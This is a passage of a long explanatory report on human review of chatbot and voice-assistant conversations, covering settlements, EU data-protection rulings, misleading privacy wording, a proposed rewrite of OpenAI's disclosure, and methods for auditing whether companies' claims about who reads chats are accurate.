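|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, 2023 | FTC | $5.8 million | Refunds averaging about $48 |
| Alexa, 2023 | US government | $25 million | Nothing, because it was a civil penalty |
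| Siri, 2025 | Users | $95 million | Up to $20 a device, for up to five devices |
| Presto, 2025 | SEC | Nothing | Nothing |
| Google Assistant, 2026 | Users | $68 million | A share of the fund |

To claim from the Siri fund, users had to declare that Siri had activated by accident during a private conversation, an odd requirement because it often activated without their noticing. The lawyers could ask for almost $30 million in fees and expenses, leaving about $65 million. That would pay the full $20 for roughly 3.3 million devices, and beyond that, the payment per device would fall. When Apple agreed to the $95 million settlement, its annual profit was about $94 billion, or $95 million around every nine hours.

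Google agreed to a $68 million settlement in January 2026, subject to the court's approval. The plaintiffs' lawyers could ask for up to a third of it.

Amazon's $25 million penalty came from a case in which the government accused it of keeping children's Alexa recordings too long and failing to honour parents' requests to delete them. Amazon denied breaking the law. The case had little to do with human listeners, though the FTC's count of 30,000 workers with access to recordings came from it. Users are also suing Amazon over Alexa recordings they say were made without their consent. In July 2025 a federal judge in Seattle let them sue as a nationwide class, but that ruling did not decide whether Amazon did anything wrong.

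The American settlements did not compensate users in other countries. In France, the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed a complaint about Siri in February 2025. The complaint relied on an account from Thomas Le Bonniec, who had listened to Siri recordings in 2019 for Globetech in Cork. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation in October 2025 and assigned it to a police unit that specialises in cybercrime. Opening an investigation does not establish that Apple broke French law.

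These payments are small for such large companies, and the public can't learn much about the law from them. A company may settle a weak claim because a trial would cost more, or a strong one because it fears losing. Apple and Google had already changed their practices in 2019 in response to newspaper reports, more than five years before they agreed to pay.

### The European duty to name recipients

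The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to tell people who will receive their personal data when it collects that data from them. The company may name the recipients or only describe their categories. In their guidance, European regulators ask companies that choose categories to be as specific as possible, including about what the recipients do and where they are. An outside firm that reads chats for OpenAI counts as a recipient, but OpenAI's own employees do not.

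In *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a version of the argument that a company can avoid this duty by removing names before it sends the data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Five people complained that the SRB's privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them. A lower court then annulled the supervisor's decision, partly because he hadn't examined whether Deloitte could identify the commenters.

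The Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify anyone. But it held that this does not affect the duty to inform, which is part of the relationship between a person and the organisation that collects her data, and applies before the organisation sends the data anywhere. The duty therefore depended on whether the SRB could identify the authors when it collected their comments, which it could. The Court also held that an opinion is personal data about its author because the two are closely linked. It sent the rest of the dispute back to the lower court.

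Constantin applies the ruling to Project Lily. When OpenAI collects a chat, it knows whose account the chat belongs to, so it must tell the user about the recipients even if de-identification prevents a contractor from working out who the user is.

The ruling doesn't settle whether OpenAI has told users enough. A complaint could start with the vendor list in OpenAI's European privacy policy, which has no category that clearly covers people who grade ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI could answer that "trusted service providers" on its help page covers them, and a regulator would have to decide whether that phrase is specific enough.

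European users can also ask a company afterwards who has received their data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that the company must normally name the actual recipients, not just the categories. In another case that year, a Finnish man asked who at his bank had looked at his records. The Court held that he could learn when and why staff had done so, but not normally which employees. If she lived in the EU, the woman with the damp flat could therefore ask OpenAI whether anyone had opened her letter. If OpenAI had already separated the chat from her account, it might reply that it could no longer tell which chat was hers.

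In 2021 the EU's data protection regulators published joint guidance on voice assistants. They treated carrying out a user's request and improving the software as separate purposes, each of which needs its own legal basis. A user's request for a weather forecast, for example, doesn't by itself justify using the recording to train the software. Under the guidance, a company that discovers an accidental recording, such as during a quality check, must delete it unless it has a valid legal basis for keeping it.

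In December 2024, Italy's data protection regulator fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT, including €9 million for processing data without an adequate legal basis, and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The case concerned how OpenAI had used personal data to train its models, not who had read users' chats. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, so the decision shows how one regulator understood the law but can't be treated as settled.

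### The cases of 2026

The two plaintiffs in the class action over Project Lily allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, according to Law360. Their claims are still unproven.

OpenAI's response to a separate lawsuit, which does not concern human readers, suggests how it may defend itself. PPC Land (2026) reported that in May 2026 a Californian user, Amargo Couture, accused OpenAI of sending ChatGPT users' queries to Meta and Google through tracking code on its website. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that she had consented through its terms and privacy policy, which tell users that it may disclose their prompts to third parties.

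If OpenAI makes the same argument about Project Lily, the court may have to decide what a user agrees to when she accepts such terms. The FTC's Ring order rejected general acceptance of terms as consent, but the judge in a private lawsuit doesn't have to follow it.

*Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu sued Meta and the American arm of the eyewear company Luxottica on 4 March, less than a week after the Swedish investigation appeared. They accused the companies of failing to disclose that workers in Kenya labelled videos from the glasses. Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer who is not described as acting for either side, thought it unclear whether Meta was liable, because its terms state that its review of users' interactions with AI "can be automated or manual". That wording is more explicit than anything Ring had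 told its customers in 2017. The plaintiffs' best answer is probably the FTC's point about headlines and fine print, because they are suing over the slogan.

On 31 August the lawyers added as plaintiffs people whom the glasses had filmed without their knowledge. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) quotes the lawyers' argument that even a bystander who agrees to be recorded has not agreed to let people overseas inspect the footage. These plaintiffs have an advantage over the wearers because they never accepted Meta's terms, but they also never bought anything from Meta, so consumer law may protect them less. Hall thinks privacy laws protect the wearers and were not designed for the people being filmed.

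Meta rejects the allegations and says it filters the data to help remove identifying information. It also says that many other companies review data in the same way. Even if that is true, it would be a weak defence against a claim of deception, which depends on what Meta's customers understood. The court has not ruled on whether the allegations are true, and the questions from data protection authorities in the UK and Kenya are not findings either.

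In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly claim that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, and also that it collected children's data without proper consent. Human review is not among the main claims, but the states are using a similar theory, that a company must not give customers reassurances it knows are false.

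### What companies can still keep to themselves

A company can follow all these rules without disclosing how many conversations its staff and contractors read. The FTC Act and the GDPR don't require it to publish that number, or how many of its classifier's flags were false. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report how they moderate content and how accurate their automated tools are, but not how many private conversations their employees open.

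Under the GDPR, a company must tell people if software alone makes decisions that seriously affect them. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious, but it does not require them to make sure users know when a person may read their conversations.

None of these laws specifically requires a company to tell a user that a reviewer opened her chat and found nothing wrong. In Europe, she may be able to find out by asking, but she would first have to suspect that someone had read it.

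## What would an honest disclosure say?

A company can obey all of these laws and write nothing false, yet still leave most of its users believing that nobody reads what they type. An honest disclosure therefore has to do more than avoid false statements, and philosophers who study lying have described other ways to mislead people.

### Lying and misleading

In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021) distinguishes lying from deliberately misleading. Lying is knowingly saying something false in order to deceive, while deliberately misleading is saying something true in order to give the audience a false belief. For example, Saul would be lying if she called herself an expert on statistics. She could mislead people into believing the same thing by truthfully mentioning that she had appeared on a United Nations statistics panel.

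In 2023 Presto falsely claimed that its drive-through system took more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention". OpenAI truthfully writes on its opt-out page that users' data helps it "better understand user needs and preferences", but a user could easily conclude that only software reads the data.

In *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* (2012), Saul rejects the common view that misleading someone is better than lying to them. According to Webber (2023), she argues that lying and misleading need not differ in the speaker's intention or the result, and need not differ much in the means. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* contrasts her argument with that of Seana Shiffrin, who thinks lying is wrong in a way that misleading isn't. One could defend a speaker who only misleads on the grounds that the listener drew the false conclusion herself and could have asked another question,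 but a user can't question a help page. Even when 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users about human readers, it got no answer before publishing.

A company's intent is hard to establish because lawyers, engineers and marketing staff may each write part of what users read, so Saul's idea of negligent misleading is more useful here. A speaker misleads negligently by making a claim that is likely to mislead people, without taking enough care to avoid this. In her example, a public health official truthfully announces that confirmed Covid rates are falling, without considering that many listeners don't know about a shortage of tests. Saul expects more care from an official than from a bartender chatting with a friend, and a company with hundreds of millions of users is in the official's position. Anthropic's two help pages give different lists of the staff who may read chats. This looks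 more like carelessness than a plan, but a user who found only the shorter list would be just as mistaken either way.

Saul also thinks experts have a duty to correct false beliefs in a way that works. At least one person who worked with ChatGPT prompts had noticed such a belief and told Cox that users probably didn't know humans were reading their chats.

A reasonable standard is that an ordinary user who reads a disclosure where she would normally come across it should end up with true beliefs about who may read her chats. This is close to the FTC's test for deception, but it doesn't require proof that the point was material.

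### How the wording misleads

False claims of automation, like Presto's, are the easiest to condemn once the facts come out. Most of the other wording in the documented cases is harder to fault because it was true or nearly true.

A company can obscure human review by not mentioning the people who do it. Before August 2019, Apple told users that Siri data "is used to help Siri and dictation", without saying who used it. When the Guardian revealed that people were grading Siri recordings, Apple responded that "a small portion of Siri requests are analyzed", according to Snell's *Apple employees listen to Siri audio samples*. Apple mentioned "reviewers" two sentences later, but the newspaper had already reported on them. The earlier wording had misled even John Gruber, who writes about Apple on his site Daring Fireball. He at first dismissed the Guardian's story, partly because he thought Apple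 saved recordings only from users who had agreed, but later called the matter "a privacy fiasco".

A simple test of such sentences is to add the missing subject. Gruber did this to Apple's slogan that what happens on your iPhone stays on your iPhone. He suggested that the billboards should have added "except for some of your Siri recordings, which we listen to".

A company can also put a true statement about human review of chats where few users will look for it. OpenAI's passage headed "Authorized human access to content" comes under the tenth of twelve headings on its general help page, after the instructions for reusing a phone number.

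Claims of anonymity often refer to how a file is labeled, but users are likely to think they refer to its contents. Apple said in 2019 that "user requests are not associated with the user's Apple ID". Even if that was true, a recording of a patient talking to her doctor may include her name, her illness and the name of her clinic. Snell called the company's response "mealy-mouthed" and said he objected to people listening at all.

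An opt-out misleads users when the company states the exceptions elsewhere. OpenAI promises on its model improvement page that after a user opts out, "new conversations will not be used to train our models". The user would have to read that page and two others to learn all the exceptions.

A company may also describe what usually happens as if it were a limit. In August 2025, contractors who read conversations with Meta's chatbot reported seeing phone numbers, email addresses and selfies (Shibu, 2025, *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*). Meta told Fortune that "we intentionally limit what personal information they see", but said in the same statement that contractors on projects about personalising the AI were allowed to see some (Fortune, 2025). So the "limit" described what Meta tried to do on some projects and didn't guarantee anything to a particular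 user.

OpenAI's phrase "a limited number of authorized OpenAI personnel" doesn't commit the company to any particular number, since any number of employees is limited. Christakis found that chatbot companies often say human review covers a small subset of chats but rarely explain when a particular user's chat becomes part of it. A real limit would be one the company could break, such as a promise that reviewers will open no more than one chat in 10,000.

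### What users need to know

These examples suggest what an honest disclosure should include. Each omission leaves users with a particular false belief, so the disclosure has to state the fact that would correct it.

The most important fact to disclose is that people read some chats. A company should use the word "read", because "access", "process" and "analyse" can also describe what software does, and under Meta's terms even "review" can be automated.

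Users also need to know who employs the readers, and phrases like "service providers" leave this unclear. Christakis recommends that companies say which vendors and teams can see the full text of chats and which receive only redacted or summarised data. The woman with the damp flat may want to know if someone in another country will summarise her letter, even if she doesn't mind a data centre there storing it.

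A disclosure should list the purposes of review next to the ways chats are chosen, because the purpose largely determines how they are chosen. If the tenant knew that annotators mostly read samples and safety reviewers mostly read flagged chats, she could work out that opting out of training would keep her letter from annotators, and that toning down her remark about killing the landlord would be the best way to keep it from safety reviewers.

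The company should state how many chats people read as both a count and a share, because either one alone can mislead. The rough guess about Project Lily is that contractors read 1.5 million chats a year, which sounds alarming, but that these came from at most one user in 600, which sounds negligible. The figures should cover a stated period and separate safety monitoring from annotation. Otherwise a company could make the share for annotation look tiny by adding millions of unread chats to the total.

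The disclosure should also say what reviewers see, which at OpenAI may include a summary of the user's memories. It should explain what the company removes before review and how often that removal fails. OpenAI has shown that a company can report this by testing its filter and publishing the results.

The consequences of human review vary greatly. A grader's work ends with a score, but a safety reviewer may close an account or pass a case on for referral to the police. Companies should tell users about both, and about any consequences they have ruled out.

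The last two points are what the opt-out doesn't stop and how long copies last. People may confuse the two. OpenAI says in its settings FAQ that turning off training does not delete chats. Google says that deleting a Gemini chat may not delete a copy that reviewers have read.

Even a complete disclosure of this kind describes the service as a whole, so the tenant can't learn from it whether anyone has read her letter. Christakis suggests that companies notify users, where feasible, when someone escalates their conversation for review, or give them a log of the kinds of access that took place. OpenAI's access log should already contain the information needed for such a notice.

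### Rewriting OpenAI's statement

OpenAI's current statement about human access is a good one to rewrite because it contains most of the important facts. Its main sentence lists the four reasons for access in 75 words. The words "read" and "people" don't appear in that sentence or the two after it.

A two-sentence version could appear directly under the switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone":

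> If this is on, OpenAI staff and contractors may read some of your chats, along with a summary of your memories, to improve ChatGPT. If it is off, they may still read chats to investigate abuse, give support, fix faults or handle legal matters, and we may still train on any chat you rate.

This version drops "limited", "authorized" and "trusted", which describe OpenAI's opinion of its reviewers. It also replaces "service providers" with "contractors". The reference to memories relies on reports about Project Lily, so OpenAI would have to correct it if the practice had changed.

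The notice also omits OpenAI's advice not to enter sensitive information. Christakis praises Google's similar advice for its candour, but argues that it can't replace the company's duty to protect whatever users do enter. He cites the European regulators' taskforce on ChatGPT, which warned companies against shifting responsibility for compliance to their users. The notice should explain what the company does so that users can decide what to type.

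A short notice can also make the practice sound worse than it is. The tenant might imagine a contractor reading her letter with her name and photograph at the top. The fuller page, one tap away, would correct this and add the other details.

| Point | What OpenAI tells users now | What the fuller page would add |
|---|---|---|
| People read chats | "Authorized human access to content" | The word "read" |
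| Who employs them | OpenAI and "trusted service providers" | What kinds of firm supply readers, and in which countries |
| Purposes | Four reasons | What readers do for each one, such as grading replies |
| How chats are chosen | "Select portions of content" go to outside firms | Whether each kind of review starts from a random sample, a flag or a user's report |
| How many | No figure | Chats read in the last quarter for each purpose, and the share of users affected |
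| What readers see | No description | Whole chats and memory summaries; no usernames for contractors; how often the filter fails |
| What may follow | Bans and referrals, on separate pages about safety | The same information in one place, including what reviewers do after a false alarm |
| What the opt-out leaves | "Unless you have opted out", after the fourth reason | The other three reasons, rated chats and security programmes |
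| How long copies last | 30 days after deletion, with exceptions | How long OpenAI keeps copies that people have read |

OpenAI could fill in most of the last column from its own records, but it would probably find the row on numbers the hardest to publish.

### Why placement and timing matter

Few people would see any of this in a privacy policy. *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) cites McDonald and Cranor's 2008 estimate that an average user would need an infeasible amount of time each year to read every policy she encounters. It also cites a 2018 finding by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch that most users agree to policies without engaging with the content. According to *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), Amos and colleagues found that privacy policies became longer and more complex over more than 20 years, and required much stronger reading skills.

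Chatbot privacy policies are longer than most. Help Net Security's *LLM privacy policies keep getting longer, denser, and nearly impossible to decode* gives an average length of about 3,346 words, 53% more than the average for general software in 2019. Reading that many words would take about 14 minutes at 240 words a minute. *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read* (Cawley, September 2026) gives a longer time for the leading chatbots. The notice under the switch would take about 13 seconds at 240 words a minute.

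Users would also need to read more than the policy. Help Net Security notes that companies tend to add to the existing text instead of revising it, and that they publish extra documents on training and on particular regions. The Stanford researchers who compared six companies had to analyse what Stanford HAI called "a web of documents" for each chatbot. A user deciding whether to ask about a rash is unlikely to do the same.

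Clearer policies would help users less if they omit human review. *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026), by Incogni, a company that sells data-removal services, compared 13 chatbots. By a standard readability formula, every policy required the reading level of a college graduate. Incogni found OpenAI the most transparent company and its policy the easiest to understand. But Incogni's 11 criteria covered matters such as training, opt-outs, and which outsiders receive data, and none covered whether people read users' conversations. OpenAI could therefore rank first for transparency even though its page on model improvement didn't mention human readers.

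This evidence that long policies fail to inform people doesn't prove that short notices succeed. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that longer policies can be harder to understand and to base decisions on. That is some reason to expect a shorter notice to do better, but a company would have to test its own notice to find out.

People can use a disclosure best when they have a choice to make. Gruber's example of good practice is the prompt that iPhones showed when a user rated a voicemail transcript as useful or not useful. Apple asked whether she wanted to submit that voicemail to the company to improve transcription, and asked her not to if she thought the speaker would be uncomfortable with it. The prompt appeared every time, and she had to press "Cancel" or "Submit" to get past it.

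Apple's prompt was well timed, and it protected the other person in the recording, whom most notices ignore. But it didn't mention that a person might listen to the voicemail, so a user could have answered it many times and still thought that only a computer would receive the recording.

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons especially need a prompt like this, because one tap can undo a user's opt-out for a whole conversation. Christakis thinks companies shouldn't let feedback override an opt-out, or should at least show a clear notice that users can't avoid. OpenAI could write, "Rating this reply lets us train on the whole chat." If people may also read the chat, the prompt should include that.

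A notice on every message would probably be a mistake, since people soon learn to dismiss a box that appears constantly. Showing it in the first chat, at the training switch and at the rating buttons would be enough.

### Would more detail help people avoid detection?

Companies could object that describing human review would help the people it is meant to catch. The objection has some force for details such as a classifier's threshold or whether a reviewer is currently reading a particular chat.

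A notice doesn't need any of these details. OpenAI already lists abuse investigations among its reasons for human access without explaining what triggers one. Anthropic has gone further and, according to Christakis, has published an account of how its classifiers monitor conversations in real time and how it summarises individual interactions to detect patterns of abuse across an account. Both companies have evidently decided that attackers gain little from a general description.

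A company can usually leave out a detail without misleading a user if she would still be right about who may read her chats, why, and what could happen as a result. It can therefore withhold its thresholds, trigger phrases, current investigations and the names of individual reviewers. It can perhaps also withhold the names of the firms that employ those reviewers, if publishing them would expose staff to bribery or threats. Users would still need to know what kind of firm each one is and where it works, and European law may entitle them to its name if they ask.

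But the test doesn't allow a company to hide that outside firms read chats, that reviewers can start a process that leads to a police report, or that opting out of training doesn't stop safety monitoring. If the company left out any of these, many users would misunderstand their own position, and the company would gain little security.

Numbers are a borderline case. An attacker learns almost nothing from the total number of flagged chats that people read in a quarter. But if a company reported only three flagged chats about biological weapons, an attacker might conclude that the software rarely notices such requests. To avoid this, the company could combine small categories or publish the figures a year late. Neither would mislead users if the company explained what it had done.

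Prominent notices would still have a drawback. Some dangerous people get caught because they don't suspect that anyone is reading, and a few might notice the sentence under the switch and use another service. No one has published evidence of how many would. Many of those who would read the notice carefully probably already know from the news that OpenAI refers users to the police.

### Would a notice silence people in crisis?

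A greater worry is that someone with suicidal thoughts might read the notice and stop talking. No experiment has tested this with chatbots, but doctors face the same problem because they promise confidentiality and must sometimes break it.

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) describes a randomised trial with 562 pupils at three high schools in California. Each pupil listened to a recording of a visit to a doctor, who promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or didn't mention it. In an anonymous questionnaire afterwards, 46.5% of those who heard either promise said they were willing to discuss sensitive matters such as sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise.

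The pupils also answered whether they would go back to the doctor:

| What the doctor promised | Pupils willing to return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| Confidentiality with exceptions | 62% |
| Complete confidentiality | 72% |

The doctor who mentioned exceptions did ten percentage points worse than the one who made an unlimited promise, which supports the objection. But that doctor still did nine points better than the one who kept quiet, though a gap of this size between groups of under 200 pupils could be due to chance.

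A company that has people review conversations can't honestly make the unlimited promise, so it must either explain the exceptions or say nothing. Which works better depends on what users assume when a company says nothing. If they are unsure whether anyone is reading, a clear explanation may reassure them, as it seems to have reassured the pupils. If they assume nobody is, silence has the same effect as an unlimited promise, and an honest notice would discourage some of them.

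Chatbot users probably include many of both kinds. The second kind may help explain why people in the survey by Tran and colleagues confided in ChatGPT despite rating such conversations sensitive. The comparison with doctors is also limited because the pupils were imagining a visit and might act differently in a real crisis. People also have more reason to trust a doctor's promise than a technology company's, because the doctor has a professional duty to keep it. Soldiers, too, have been less willing to report suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire that would reach mental health staff.

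The wording of the notice could reduce the harm. Someone who reads only that "people may read your chats" may expect the police to come to her home. If OpenAI still follows its 2025 policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police, it should say so next to any mention of human review in a conversation about suicide. The trial's researchers wanted further work to find a statement that explains the limits of confidentiality without putting adolescents off. AI companies could test such statements with invented chats, just as the trial used recordings of an invented doctor, so they would not have to experiment on people in crisis.

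A company could also change its practice so that the disclosure is more reassuring. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode", a separate part of the chatbot for subjects such as health. The company would not train on these conversations, use them for advertising or include them in random samples for quality checks. People could read them only in exceptional cases, under set criteria, and the company would log each access. The interface would explain in plain language what the company kept, for how long, and who could see it. A user in distress would then learn that a person might read her chat in an emergency, which is easier to accept than learning that a contractor might grade the chatbot's reply to her.

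### Don't users ignore notices anyway?

Many users ignore disclosures, and some would ignore this one. But most of the evidence concerns long policies that people must accept before using a service. Someone who opens the settings to decide whether OpenAI may train on her chats has already shown an interest in the subject. She would probably read a sentence directly under the switch, since that would take less time than finding the switch did.

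A clear notice can also help people who never read it, because journalists, researchers and regulators read companies' statements and former reviewers can contradict them. A single contractor can disprove a claim that contractors don't see users' memories, but a promise to "better understand user needs and preferences" is too vague to disprove.

The objection does show that a notice isn't enough for consent. If a company knows that most users won't read its notice, it can't treat an unchanged setting as agreement. The default then matters more than the wording. Apple's opt-in for Siri grading, for example, protected even iPhone owners who ignored the company's privacy notices.

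## How could outsiders check what a company says?

A user who turns off the training setting can't see whether the company respects that choice, or whether a contractor still reads her chats. In the documented cases, the public usually learned what reviewers did because one of them told a journalist.

| Case | Who had the evidence | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| SpinVox, 2009 | A former worker and a source at the company | BBC |
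| Amazon Alexa, 2019 | Reviewers | Bloomberg |
| Google Assistant, 2019 | A subcontractor's worker | VRT |
| Apple Siri, 2019 | A contractor | The Guardian |
| Skype and Cortana, 2019 | Contractors | Motherboard |
| Facebook Messenger, 2019 | Contractors | Bloomberg |
| Ring, 2019 and 2023 | Employees | Journalists, then the FTC |
| Presto, 2023 | The company | Presto, once it knew the SEC was investigating |
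| Meta's chatbot, 2025 | Contractors | Business Insider |
| Meta's glasses, 2026 | Sama's employees | Two Swedish newspapers |
| ChatGPT, 2026 | Insiders with internal documents | 404 Media |

Insiders gave journalists the evidence in nine of the 11 cases. Ring is a mixed case. Journalists reported in 2019 that its staff in Ukraine could open customers' videos, and the FTC added the worst details in 2023. No auditor uncovered any of the practices.

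The tally probably exaggerates the importance of leaks. Companies that told users about their reviewers from the start caused no scandal, and practices that no insider revealed aren't in the table. The tally also can't show that audits fail, because hardly anyone had audited these claims.

### Workers who speak out

A reviewer knows what appears on her screen, so she can dispute a company's claims about it better than any outsider can. She usually doesn't know how many other people do the same work or how the company chose the conversations. Facebook's contractors didn't know where their recordings came from. This helps explain why the leaks about Meta's glasses and Project Lily contained vivid examples but no error rates.

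This kind of check is risky for the worker, who has normally signed a confidentiality agreement and may lose her job, as Sama's staff did after the reports on Meta's glasses.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, protects some whistleblowers but would do little for the people in the table. It covers a developer's own employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the law or a danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Project Lily contractors worked for outside firms and graded ChatGPT's tone, and their evidence went to a journalist.

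An employee who objected to how OpenAI handled an account like Van Rootselaar's probably couldn't rely on SB 53 either, because an attack on the scale of Tumbler Ridge falls below the law's threshold. California's older whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected breach of any law to the authorities, but it is of little use to an annotator in Nairobi.

European law fits these cases better. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers privacy and data protection, and it protects people who work for contractors and subcontractors. It also protects someone who goes public if they first reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action, or if reporting it would probably have led to retaliation.

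Going to a regulator can be slow. Le Bonniec, the former Siri listener, wrote to European data protection authorities in 2020, and Paris prosecutors opened their investigation in 2025.

Some confidentiality is justified because reviewers know users' secrets. A better confidentiality agreement would forbid reviewers to repeat what users wrote but let them describe the job, including what they see on screen, what the guidelines require and how often the filter misses a name. A company that believes its disclosure is accurate would lose little by allowing this.

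### Planted conversations

Outsiders can also test for human review without help from anyone at the company. An auditor could write chats that contain a detail found nowhere else, then watch for signs that a person has read them. For example, she might ask a chatbot for help with a complaint to a café whose name she has invented, and put up a web page for the café. If someone searches for that name and visits the page, a person may have read the chat. This could plausibly work, since Google's reviewers did search for names they couldn't spell.

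Suppose people read a share *p* of all chats, and a reader leaves a trace with probability *f*. Each planted chat then produces a trace with probability *pf*, so the chance that *n* planted chats produce at least one trace is 1 − (1 − *pf*)^*n*. The table gives the number of chats an auditor would need to plant for a 95% chance of at least one trace.

| Share of chats that people read | Every reader leaves a trace | One reader in 10 does | One in 100 does |
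|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,500 | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| 0.003% | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |

The first row uses the share of audio clips that Google reported in 2019. The second is a rough guess for Project Lily that assumes contractors read 1.5 million chats a year and people have about a billion conversations with ChatGPT a week.

The right-hand columns are more realistic. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is designed to remove names, phone numbers and private web addresses, which would be the most convenient traces. A reviewer grading tone has no reason to look up a café and may work on a locked-down computer.

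Finding no trace of a reader in planted test chats is only weak evidence that nobody reads users' chats. If people read 0.2% of chats (*p*) and one reader in 100 leaves a trace (*f*), an auditor who plants 1,500 chats has a 97% chance of seeing nothing. After *n* chats with no trace, she can say only that *pf* is probably below about 3/*n*. A low *pf* could mean that people read few chats, or that they read many but rarely leave a trace.

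A visit to the café's page is ambiguous too, because search engines and security software also open web pages. The auditor would need to compare the page's visits with those to similar pages whose names she never typed into a chat. Planting thousands of chats could also cause the reading she is trying to measure, because a group of new accounts sending 15,000 similar messages looks like spam and might lead a safety reviewer to open the chats.

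A version of this test worked on SpinVox, when the BBC got five different transcripts of one message. People handled most messages and customers saw what those people typed, so *p* and *f* were both high. Even if people had handled only half the messages, five attempts would have had a 97% chance of reaching a person at least once. The same approach could have caught Presto, whose human agents entered orders while the driver waited. It works much less well on chatbots, where reviewers read a small sample of conversations later and users never see their work.

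For chatbots, the test is most useful for checking an absolute promise. Meta says that nobody, including Meta, can read an Incognito Chat, and one confirmed human response would disprove that. An auditor could also plant bland chats in accounts with training turned off, to test whether opting out stops annotation. The chats should not contain threats, because a reviewer might send them to the police.

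A newspaper or a university could pay for a small test. A serious test of ChatGPT would probably need OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI could then exclude the test accounts from review.

### Published counts

A company could publish how many conversations people read for each purpose, so that outsiders don't have to guess. The figures would replace phrases such as "select portions of content" with claims that someone could check, and publishing them would take little work if the company already logs each access.

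The EU's Digital Services Act requires something similar for content moderation. The largest online platforms must report how many people moderate content in each of the EU's official languages, and what qualifications and training they have. After the first reports in 2023, EU officials pointed out that X had 2,294 moderators for the EU, while YouTube had 16,974. The comparison was rough, because the platforms differ in size and may count differently, but outsiders had little basis for making it before the reports.

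Figures on how many people review chatbot conversations in each language might show that a company had no safety reviewer who could read Finnish, so whoever judged a Finnish user's supposed threat would be relying on a translation. But staff numbers don't show how many conversations are read, which matters more to users. A company could employ the same 300 people for two years while doubling the number of chats each one opened.

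How a company defines a figure matters as much as the figure itself, as Presto's 95% automation rate showed. A chatbot company could leave out chats that a reviewer saw only in part, or count 40 conversations from one user as a single case. It should publish its counting rule next to the figure.

Outsiders would still depend on the company's word, though they could check some figures against other records. The US clearing house for reports of child exploitation publishes its own count of each company's reports, so OpenAI would struggle to misstate that number for long. No comparable body counts the threats that AI companies refer to the police. If police forces published how many such referrals they received and how many led to a charge or another intervention, the public could check OpenAI's total of more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026 and get some idea of how many were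 false alarms.

Outsiders can also use arithmetic to spot a bad figure. If a company with 300 full-time graders reported that people had read 10,000 chats in a year, each grader would have read about 33, which is hard to believe.

### From access log to finding

An auditor with access to the company's records could check much more. OpenAI gives four reasons for opening users' content and says it logs every access, so the auditor could check the logged accesses against those reasons. Suppose the log for one quarter lists 400,000 accesses, each with the time, the chat, the person who read it and the stated reason.

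The auditor first has to find out whether the log is complete. She asks staff to open test chats by every route they have, including the reviewers' tool, the support desk, the engineers' direct access to the database and any copy a contractor holds. Then she checks whether each opening appears in the log. She can also compare the log with contractors' invoices. If a contractor charged for grading 90,000 chats and the log shows its staff opening 60,000, either the bill is wrong or people read 30,000 chats that the log doesn't include.

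Next she draws 300 openings at random and looks for evidence of the stated reason that the reader didn't create:

- **Abuse or security:** a classifier's flag, a user's report or an incident file from before the opening.
- **Support and faults:** a customer's request or an engineer's fault report.
- **Legal matters:** a court order or other legal request that covers the account.
- **Improving models:** a record that the user's training setting was on when the chat took place.

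She can do most of this without reading the chats. Otherwise the audit would add another stranger to the people who have read them.

Suppose 288 of the openings have the right evidence. Seven have no flag, request or fault report. In the other five, a contractor graded the chat of a user who had opted out. The auditor must check whether those five users had rated a reply, which would have overridden the opt-out. If none had, 12 openings failed, or 4% of the sample. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between 2% and 7%, or 8,000 to 28,000 openings in the quarter. She would report that OpenAI's statement was inaccurate for that period, and give the estimated failure rate and the two kinds of failure.

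A random sample can reveal common failures but will often miss a single dishonest employee. If someone had opened 200 chats out of curiosity, the 300 sampled openings would have only about a 14% chance of including any of them. The auditor would also search the whole log for odd patterns, such as one reader returning to the same user or opening chats outside working hours. The Ring employee who watched thousands of recordings from women's cameras would have stood out in such a log, if Ring had kept and checked one.

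The method can't detect reading that leaves no entry, such as when a reviewer pastes a chat into a chatroom and her colleagues read it there. It also tests only whether staff followed the company's rule, not whether the rule was narrow, and almost any opening of a chat could pass as fixing "issues affecting the product experience".

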